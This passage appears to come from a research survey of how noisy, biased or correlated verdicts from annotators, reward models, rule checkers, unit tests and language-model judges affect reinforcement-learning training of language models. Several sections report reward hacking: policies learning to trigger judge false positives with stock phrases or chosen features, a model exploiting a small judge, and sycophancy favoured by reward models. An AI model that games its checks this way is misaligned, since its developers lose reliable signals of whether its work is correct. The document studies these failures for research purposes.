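With limited data, the flips do harm because a smaller difference is harder to detect. For close pairs, a flip rate of 20% means the developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons for the same reliability.

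Systematic differences between annotators can make a reward model rank two options in the wrong order, even with unlimited data. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which most people slightly prefer one option and a minority strongly prefers the other. Suppose 70% of people value option A one point above option B, and 30% value it five points below. A is then worth 0.8 points less than B on average, but it wins 51% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks it first. The paper proposes a different loss function, which recovers the order of the average values if people's tastes vary symmetrically around the average. In a simulation with models of real users, this loss reduced disagreement with the population's preferences from 12% to 8%.

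### Annotators whose errors lean one way

Human ratings can be very unstable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined the public datasets PRISM, in which people rated AI responses, and PluriHarms, in which they rated how harmful prompts were. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for the same way of sabotaging a nuclear reactor. When an annotator rated two equivalent prompts, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

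Ghafouri and colleagues argue that swings like these don't average out, because in PluriHarms the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.19 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. If inconsistent annotators lean one way, hiring more of them shifts the average rating as well as adding spread.

This evidence doesn't show which group is closer to the truth, since nobody has the true harm ratings. Part of the link may also be mechanical, because an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The comparison of similar prompts used 100 annotators but only seven pairs of prompts.

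One objection is that a richer statistical model, with separate terms for each annotator and item, could account for these patterns. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that some ratings don't reflect any preference, and that developers should exclude or down-weight them instead of modelling them as noise around a preference. They leave open whether this would produce better reward models.

### Length, hedging and agreement

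Trained reward models also have biases of their own. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, four of them at or near the state of the art. In one test, each model scored a correct and a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem. The oldest model did no better than chance when the two answers had similar lengths, but it usually preferred the correct answer when it was long-winded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, penalised length instead and did worse when the correct answer was long.

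All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it contained a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer contained the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user. On questions where a model otherwise ranked the correct answer higher, a wrong answer suggested by the user outscored it 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

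*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures this last bias on each prompt by comparing the average scores of 64 agreeing and 64 corrective responses. The agreeing responses score higher on some prompts and lower on others, so subtracting a single average bias from all agreeing responses would not remove the bias on each prompt.

A bias towards length could still satisfy the 1970 condition on a particular set of outputs. Suppose a reward model scores every long answer 1 too high and every short answer 1 too low, and half of the answers at each level of true reward are long. The errors then average zero at every level. If the optimiser shifts the policy until 90% of its answers are long, the errors average +0.8. So whether the errors average zero depends on the outputs as well as the reward model.

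The same dependence limits what a developer can learn from a fixed audit set. Lamparth and colleagues consider a developer who changes a reward model to remove one bias. They prove that no measure computed on such a set can always distinguish a successful change from one that moves the bias to another feature or lowers the true reward, even if the developer knows the true reward of every audited answer. Measuring several features of the optimised policy's outputs does distinguish these cases.

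### Audits of checkers, tests and judges

Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. Over 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but only 86% of the correct answers passed on average, and 78% on one difficult dataset.

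A precision of 99% does not imply a false-positive rate of 1%, because precision also depends on the share of answers that are correct. If 90% of the answers are correct and 86% of those pass, a precision of 99% means that nearly 8% of the wrong answers also pass.

Many of the rejections have trivial causes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, and submitted them to four checker configurations. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites within their intended scope. For one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Real answers do not contain these variations in the same proportions, so the figures are not error rates for any actual model.

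Xin also found false positives that depend entirely on the size of the reference answer. One configuration accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. It accepted 16% of these answers overall, which is the share of references in the test that were 10,000 or more. A false-positive rate alone would not show this dependence on size.

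Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, checked 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. This is a share of the rejected answers, not of all correct answers, so it isn't a false-negative rate. If a checker rejected 20% of all answers and never accepted a wrong one, the same share would mean a false-negative rate of about 9%.

Unit tests more often err by accepting wrong programs. However, when Gupta and Joshi studied MBPP, a set of programming problems, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed more extensive ones proved wrong on inspection. In another study, an automated attacker repeatedly searched for wrong patches that would pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Ordinary wrong patches, which aren't selected to pass the tests,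 may pass much less often. Tests written by language models erred in the other direction, and 61.9% of them wrongly rejected the reference solution.

Model judges usually lean towards accepting. The table gives error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected, with $J$ calculated from them.

| Source of the verdict | $FP$ | $FN$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 problems | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
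| Language-model judge, MATH-500 problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak judge, medical grading criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge, science grading criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

The rows use different test sets, so most are not directly comparable. But if the first two sources judged the same answers and made mistakes at random, the rule-based checker would rank above the judge, because its rescaled values of 0 and 1.12 lie inside the judge's values of −0.67 and 1.32. AceMath is an exception to the general pattern, since it rejects many correct answers and accepts few wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends more on what a verifier checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule, a test or a model.

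Modeling mistakes as random also fits some judges poorly. These judges can accept a response that consists of only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Such responses raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B but only 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. A judge's error rate on ordinary wrong answers is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on a policy that has learned to write such responses.

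### Errors that change with the policy

An audit uses a fixed set of answers, but optimisation changes the answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge all the models' solutions without seeing the reference answers. The judges found strong models' mistakes harder to detect than weak models' mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge's true-negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejects, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models writing the answers became stronger. Its average error on wrong answers therefore rose from +0.32 to +0.83.

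A correction fitted to the weaker model's answers would then fail. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both models, $J$ is 0.58 for the weaker model's answers, and rescaling gives wrong answers an average score of 0 and correct ones an average of 1. For the stronger model's answers, $J$ is only 0.07, and the same rescaling gives wrong answers an average of 0.88.

The false-negative rate depends on problem difficulty. The judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Training a policy on harder problems would therefore also change the average error on correct answers.

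Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than following one through training, so their results are only indirect evidence of drift within a training run. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern for rule-based checkers, which recognised a smaller share of correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones. Xu and colleagues examined answers produced during training and found that the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of them on average. By the end of training, the checker had wrongly rejected at least one answer for about half of the prompts. This count is cumulative, so its rise does not show that the checker was getting worse.

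### Errors that occur together

Many training methods draw a group of answers to each prompt and compare each answer's score with the group's average. Independent mistakes would partly cancel in that average. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how far they do, using 24,998 groups of eight answers from a small Qwen model. The correlation between the mistakes on two answers in the same group was 0.53. If $k$ verdicts have a common correlation $\rho$, their average is as precise as the average of

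$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent verdicts. For eight answers with a correlation of 0.53, this is 1.7. The correlation was near zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

Some of this correlation may arise only because prompts differ in difficulty, as Xin acknowledges. Suppose a checker never errs on half of the prompts and errs on 60% of the answers to the other half, independently for each answer. Across all prompts, mistakes within a group then have a correlation of 0.43.

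The harm also depends on which answers the mistakes affect. If all eight answers are correct and the checker rejects them all, the error doesn't change their ranking. If only five are correct and the checker rejects those five because of their format, they tie with the three wrong ones, and the optimiser can't distinguish them. If the checker also accepts the three wrong answers, it errs on all eight, as in the first case, but now it ranks the wrong answers above the correct ones.

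Judges also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. The judges' mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote.

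Differences in difficulty explained only 7% of this gap, or 14% with a finer measure of difficulty. However, the annotators disagreed strongly on a third of the items, so some of the shared mistakes may be reasonable minority views. Adding more judges of the same kind would help little, because at a correlation of 0.39 even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

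## Training experiments with injected noise

An experimenter with an accurate checker can corrupt its verdicts, train a model on the corrupted verdicts, and then test the model with the accurate ones. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) did this in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, with four kinds of noise. Each response has the same expected reward under all four, so the experiment is a close test of whether noise with equal means has equal effects.

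### Four ways to flip a test result

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, an open language model, on 374 programming problems from MBPP, each with three unit tests. For each problem the model writes a group of 16 programs, and a program's reward is the share of tests it passes. The noise then flips results with probability $f$, turning passes into fails and fails into passes. In every version, a program that really passes a share $R$ of its tests has an expected reward of

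$$f+(1-2f)R .$$

At $f=10\%$, a fully correct program scores 0.9 on average and one that fails every test scores 0.1. The versions differ only in which results flip together. The table shows the best score each model reached on 90 other problems with accurate tests, averaged over the number of runs in brackets. GLM4 9B is another open model.

| What flips together (10% noise) | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
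|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.900 (4) | 0.905 (3) |
| Nothing: each result flips separately | 0.854 (2) | 0.875 (1) |
| All results of one program | 0.864 (2) | 0.866 (1) |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 (2) | 0.891 (1) |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891 (6) | 0.900 (3) |

Before training, the models scored 0.487 and 0.609.

The reward of any single program has the same distribution whether a test flips separately for each program or for all 16 at once. Rothschild and Stiglitz's order therefore ranks these two kinds of noise as equal, but Qwen3 8B scored 0.854 with separate flips and 0.893 with shared ones. The order also ranks separate and shared flips as equal when all of a program's results flip together, but the scores were 0.864 with separate flips and 0.891 with shared ones.

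The evidence for this gap is decent but limited. Qwen's eight runs with shared errors average 0.03 higher than its four runs with separate errors, about four times the standard error implied by the variation between runs. That standard error doesn't account for the choice of problems, because all the runs used the same 90. The comparison also uses each run's best checkpoint, although Qwen's final scores show a similar gap. Plesner and colleagues warn that the size and reliability of the differences remain uncertain because most settings had only one or two runs.

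### Equal rewards, unequal advantages

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does not use the rewards directly. It turns each program's reward into an advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{S_i-\text{mean}(S_1,\dots,S_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(S_1,\dots,S_{16})},$$

and makes programs with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation is a nonlinear step, so two kinds of noise with the same expected rewards can produce different expected advantages.

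Suppose one program in a group of 16 is right, and each program either passes or fails. With exact verdicts, the right program has an advantage of 3.87. If the noise flips all 16 verdicts together, every advantage changes sign, so at a 10% flip rate the right program's expected advantage is $0.9\times3.87-0.1\times3.87=3.10$. If each verdict flips separately at the same rate, an average of 1.5 of the 15 wrong programs also pass, and the right program's expected advantage falls to 2.28. In both cases the expected reward is 0.9 for the right program and 0.1 for a wrong one.

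The difference is greatest in lopsided groups. If eight of the 16 programs are right, both kinds of noise leave about 80% of the original advantage. If all 16 are right, flipping the whole group leaves them tied, so the model learns nothing from the group. Separate flips mark at least one program wrong 81% of the time, and GRPO then penalises it even though it is correct. These penalties cancel on average but make the updates more erratic. A model that already solves most problems produces many of these lopsided groups.

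Two details of the experiment complicate this account. GRPO limits how far one batch of rewards can change the model, so a smaller expected advantage does not shrink every update in proportion. Plesner and colleagues also gave a reward of −0.25 to any response without a code block and never added noise to this penalty, so the model learned to finish its answers in the right format even when training was very noisy.

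### More flips

Plesner and colleagues also varied the flip rate for whole groups, with three to six runs of Qwen3 8B at each rate. They averaged the scores from two fixed late checkpoints, which avoids picking the best checkpoint.

| Flip rate | Mean score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | 0.014 |
| 10% | 0.884 | 0.018 |
| 20% | 0.884 | 0.012 |
| 30% | 0.870 | 0.004 |
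| 40% | 0.806 | 0.031 |
| 50% | 0.355 | 0.339 |

At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment is compatible with both no harm and a noticeable loss. At 50% noise, the test results carry no information, and the final results vary widely between runs. A developer who trains only one model would face that variation as well as the lower mean.

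Apart from the format penalty, raising the flip rate is a mean-preserving spread as far as GRPO is concerned. A higher flip rate pulls the mean score towards one half, but GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive constant, doesn't change the advantages. For any flip rate below 50%, we can therefore undo the pull by rescaling the scores as before, here by subtracting $f$ and dividing by $1-2f$. A pass is then worth 1.125 and a fail −0.125 at a 10% flip rate, compared with 1.33 and −0.33 at 20%. The results are consistent with the ranking this implies, but the differences up to 30% are too small to confirm it.

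### The sign and speed of learning

*Rate or Fate?* analyses pass-or-fail verdicts that err at random and separately for each answer. With large groups, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong answers by

$$\frac{J}{\mathrm{SD}(S)},$$

where $J$ is one minus the two error rates and $\mathrm{SD}(S)$ is the standard deviation of the noisy verdicts. If $w$ is the share of wrong answers to a prompt, then in the simplest version of the model it changes at the rate

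$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\mathrm{SD}(S)}\,w^2(1-w)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Wrong answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, they have no tendency to do either.

In this formula, the ratio $\mathrm{SD}(S)/J$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts, rescaled so that their average equals the true reward. A mean-preserving spread of the rescaled verdicts raises that standard deviation and so slows learning, which means that when the 1970 order ranks two checks, it predicts which one slows learning more. When errors are random, independent and freshly drawn, variance also ranks the checks, including pairs that the 1970 order leaves unranked.

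*Rate or Fate?* tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, or two passes through the data, with no KL penalty. Each result is an average of five runs. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

| $J$ | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
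| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

At $J=0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The paper connects this to its long-run rates of convergence, but those rates imply that false negatives eventually do more harm. The share of wrong answers would eventually fall as $1/t^2$ without false negatives and only as $1/t$ with them.

The formula for the advantage does explain the result. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, $J/\mathrm{SD}(S)$ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives, so learning starts more than twice as fast with false negatives. The two speeds are equal when half the answers are right, and above that point false positives slow learning less. This happens because a check that never accepts a wrong answer is good at picking out right answers when they are rare. Once wrong answers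 are the rare ones, a check that never rejects a right answer is better at picking them out. The finding that false positives slow learning more may therefore hold only for problems the model usually fails.

Gupta and Joshi cite a paper by Plesner and colleagues for the advice to favour checkers that rarely accept wrong answers, but the paper's current version does not support it. In its runs with unequal error rates, one random decision determines whether all the passing results in a group are changed to fails, and another determines whether all the failing results are changed to passes. If only one of these changes happens, all programs in the group get the same reward and the model learns nothing about correctness from them. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from the format penalty, so the runs can't show which error is worse.

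*Rate or Fate?* predicts that training with any positive $J$ eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with exact verdicts. The experiment was too short to confirm this, since the runs with $J=0.3$ ended 4.8 and 6.2 points below the clean ones. The prediction also assumes no KL penalty. With a penalty, the reward and the penalty balance at a share of wrong answers that depends on $J$, so noise also lowers the final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes in which random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

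*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that noise in language-model judges affects GRPO when it is large relative to the true differences in reward within a group. The paper estimates the noise by rewording a response without changing its meaning and measuring how much the judge's score moves.

### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang's (2026) conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* seems to contradict that of Plesner and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with wrong answer keys. These keys were the model's own mistakes, taken from an earlier study that had reported good results from training on them. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong keys were correct and removed them, leaving 12,769 problems.

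A model trained with every answer key wrong scored 9 points lower on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, than one trained on correct keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Averaged across the benchmarks, the gap from training on correct keys grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%. At 50%, Zhu and Kang also tried five modified training algorithms, one of which was given the true error rates. None consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct keys.

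A wrong answer key causes the same mistakes every time a problem comes up, while Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips each time. Their runs went through the 374 problems about 33 times, so at a 20% flip rate practically every problem received mostly correct verdicts. If 20% of the keys are wrong, right answers to one problem in five never pass, however long training lasts.

The wrong keys also reward mistakes that the model tends to make. On a problem with such a key, right answers always fail and a wrong answer that the model often gives passes, so $J$ is negative for that problem even if it is positive over the whole dataset. The model matched the wrong keys easily, and its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct keys. When the key is an arbitrary number, almost no answer matches it, so $J$ is close to zero and the theory predicts no change. But training on random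 numbers left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, a drop that the theory does not explain.

The measured losses differ less than the papers' titles suggest. Zhu and Kang report a loss of 1.5 points with 10% of keys wrong. That is within the confidence interval Plesner and colleagues report for 10% flips, which runs from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 1.8. The losses from the two kinds of noise differ more clearly at higher error rates, but the tasks, models and training lengths also differ.

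Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes people had made. They checked 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 62% of the reference queries. Five larger models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original queries than when trained on the corrected ones.

Results also depend on the model. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions reduced Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. In another, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gain did not transfer to other model families, and researchers disagree about its cause. Of the 46 training studies in their survey, 44 use a Qwen model, so the apparent tolerance of noise may partly reflect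 what the Qwen models had already learned.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A model can't learn anything from random errors, because changing its answers doesn't change how often they occur. Other errors depend on a feature of the response, and a model can learn to produce or avoid that feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds on arithmetic problems, where they could add chosen errors to an exact checker and follow them through training.

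Moderate random noise delayed learning but had little effect on the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers with a particular feature had much the same effect, because the model learned to avoid the feature. Accepting wrong answers with a particular feature was far more harmful. Accuracy sometimes rose and then stalled at a low level, and sometimes collapsed almost to zero.

Suppose two checkers each accept 1% of wrong answers at the start of training and never reject a correct one. One errs at random, so its $J$ stays at 0.99 and it does almost no harm. The other accepts any answer with a certain feature, which 1% of wrong answers have at the start. Training makes answers with that feature more common, and the share of wrong answers that pass can approach 100%. At the start, the two checkers give the same distribution of scores at each level of true reward, so no ordering of those distributions,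 by spread or by anything else, can be used to distinguish the checkers.

The outcome then depends on whether the feature is compatible with correct answers. If it is, training stalls once nearly every answer passes, because equal rewards do not favor one answer over another. If the feature interferes with solving the problem, the model also loses abilities it had before. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy in these experiments fell more when answers with the feature had a larger scoring advantage and when the feature was more common at the start. The model did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time.

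Gupta and Joshi's survey includes the following comparisons of training outcomes. Tasks and models differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Error in the reward | Score with the error | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Random: rewards for 40% of questions flipped | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| A rule-based checker's rejections of correct answers | 51.8 | 54.5 |
| Learnable false positives, feature compatible with correct answers | 64.3 | 85.6 |
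| Learnable false positives, feature that interferes with them | 0.6 | 85.6 |

A higher error rate can be less harmful. Egashira and colleagues describe false positives that were unevenly distributed around the correct answer and made training collapse, while a symmetric version with strictly more errors only made it stall.

Model judges can produce similar failures without injected errors. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's real score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. The peak was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. Each result comes from a single run, and the paper does not establish what the model exploited.

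### Noise in preference labels

These experiments all add noise directly to the reward, whereas a reward model trained on comparisons picks up noise from its labels, and the resulting errors no longer change once it is trained. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one. The large model's score first rose roughly as the square root of the KL divergence and later fell. They also varied the amount of training data but did not find an equally simple rule for its effect.

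Aouad and colleagues proposed such a rule. In their theory, the true rewards of possible responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $a$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget $K$, the gain in mean true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2aM)\}} .$$

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The first uses the fact that responses chosen without knowledge of the rewards have normally distributed rewards. By a standard inequality, a policy with divergence $K$ from such a choice can gain at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$, and the best $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second uses the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. The policy therefore cannot expect to do better than the best relevant response among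 those $2M$, and the expected maximum of $2M$ normal draws grows only as $\sqrt{\log M}$.

This bound does not depend on noise in the labels, because the counting argument holds for any labels. Aouad and colleagues also prove that some sets of comparisons achieve a gain of the same order. They compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and rank the responses by share of wins. Noisy labels cause mistakes in this ranking, but the mistakes become negligible as the number of comparisons grows.

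The data limit grows slowly with $M$, which makes noise seem to do little harm. If every response were relevant to every prompt, raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000 would lift the limit only from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$. If label noise did as much damage as losing nine-tenths of the 300,000 comparisons, the limit would drop by just 9%. The slow growth also means that making up for a modest loss in reward would take a great deal of extra data.

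Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidate responses per prompt. For the noisy version, they drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them, and kept the starting model, comparisons and test responses the same.

The $\sqrt{\log M}$ growth described earlier also appeared with noisy labels, but the fits were looser, with an $R^2$ of 0.947 to 0.963, compared with 0.970 to 0.992 without noise. Each fit has its own intercept and slope, so a good fit shows that the growth has a similar shape with noise, but not that the reward is equally high.

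The noise changes a third of the labels, but these errors are milder than random flips at the same rate because the Bradley-Terry formula mostly changes the labels of pairs with similar rewards, where picking the worse response loses little reward. The noise also changes the scale of the learned scores. If the better response always wins, the training loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, so the data don't limit the gap. With labels drawn from the formula, the loss is lowest when the gap equals the true difference in reward. The comparison therefore does not hold the average score fixed while varying only its spread, although changes of scale don't affect which response best-of-$n$ picks.

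Like the simpler normal model of best-of-$n$, the theory doesn't explain the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues saw. The proxy in Aouad and colleagues' proof is the average true reward given the data, so the policy that optimises it is a correcting optimiser, and a larger KL budget can never lower its expected true reward. This guarantee doesn't hold for a proxy that is fitted in practice and taken at face value.

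### Adding unbiased noise on purpose

*ReDit* (2025) adds normal noise with mean zero to the discrete rewards used to train language models, which varies only the spread of the raw score and keeps its average at the true reward. None of the experiments with flipped verdicts, wrong keys or noisy labels does this. *ReDit* reports that training converges faster with the noise than without it, the reverse of what a ranking by spread would suggest.

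The paper argues theoretically that more variable rewards can reduce the lower bound on training time, but this does not show that training is actually faster. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) cites a related theorem by Razin and colleagues, which links faster training to higher reward variance across responses. That variance could come from real differences in quality or from errors, and only the real differences can steer training towards better responses.

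Noise also causes updates when all the answers in a group would otherwise have the same reward. Without noise, GRPO makes no update for such a group. With noise, one answer scores highest by chance, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even a tiny lead into a full-sized advantage. These random updates favour no answer on average, but they still change the model.

To illustrate how such movement might help, Plesner and colleagues searched for the lowest point of the Ackley function, a standard test surface with many shallow dips. Without noise the search stayed near the dip where it began, while some searches with noisy rewards moved towards the lowest point. These are a few recorded paths on a two-dimensional surface, so they show only that noise can help an optimiser that is stuck. Best-of-$n$ cannot get stuck in this way because it compares all its candidates directly, so exact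 scores are always best for it but need not be for training.

A fuller test would separate freshly drawn noise from fixed errors. *Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization* (2026) uses such a design outside language models. In one condition it adds new normal noise with a chosen standard deviation each time the optimiser queries the reward, and in another it adds the same distortion every time.

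*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) compares picking the best of four responses by one score from a language-model judge with picking it by the mean of eight scores. The single score is a mean-preserving spread of the mean of eight, so developers could test the 1970 order directly on real judges by training one policy on each. Averaging would not remove a bias that all eight scores share, but this bias would be the same for both policies at the start of training.
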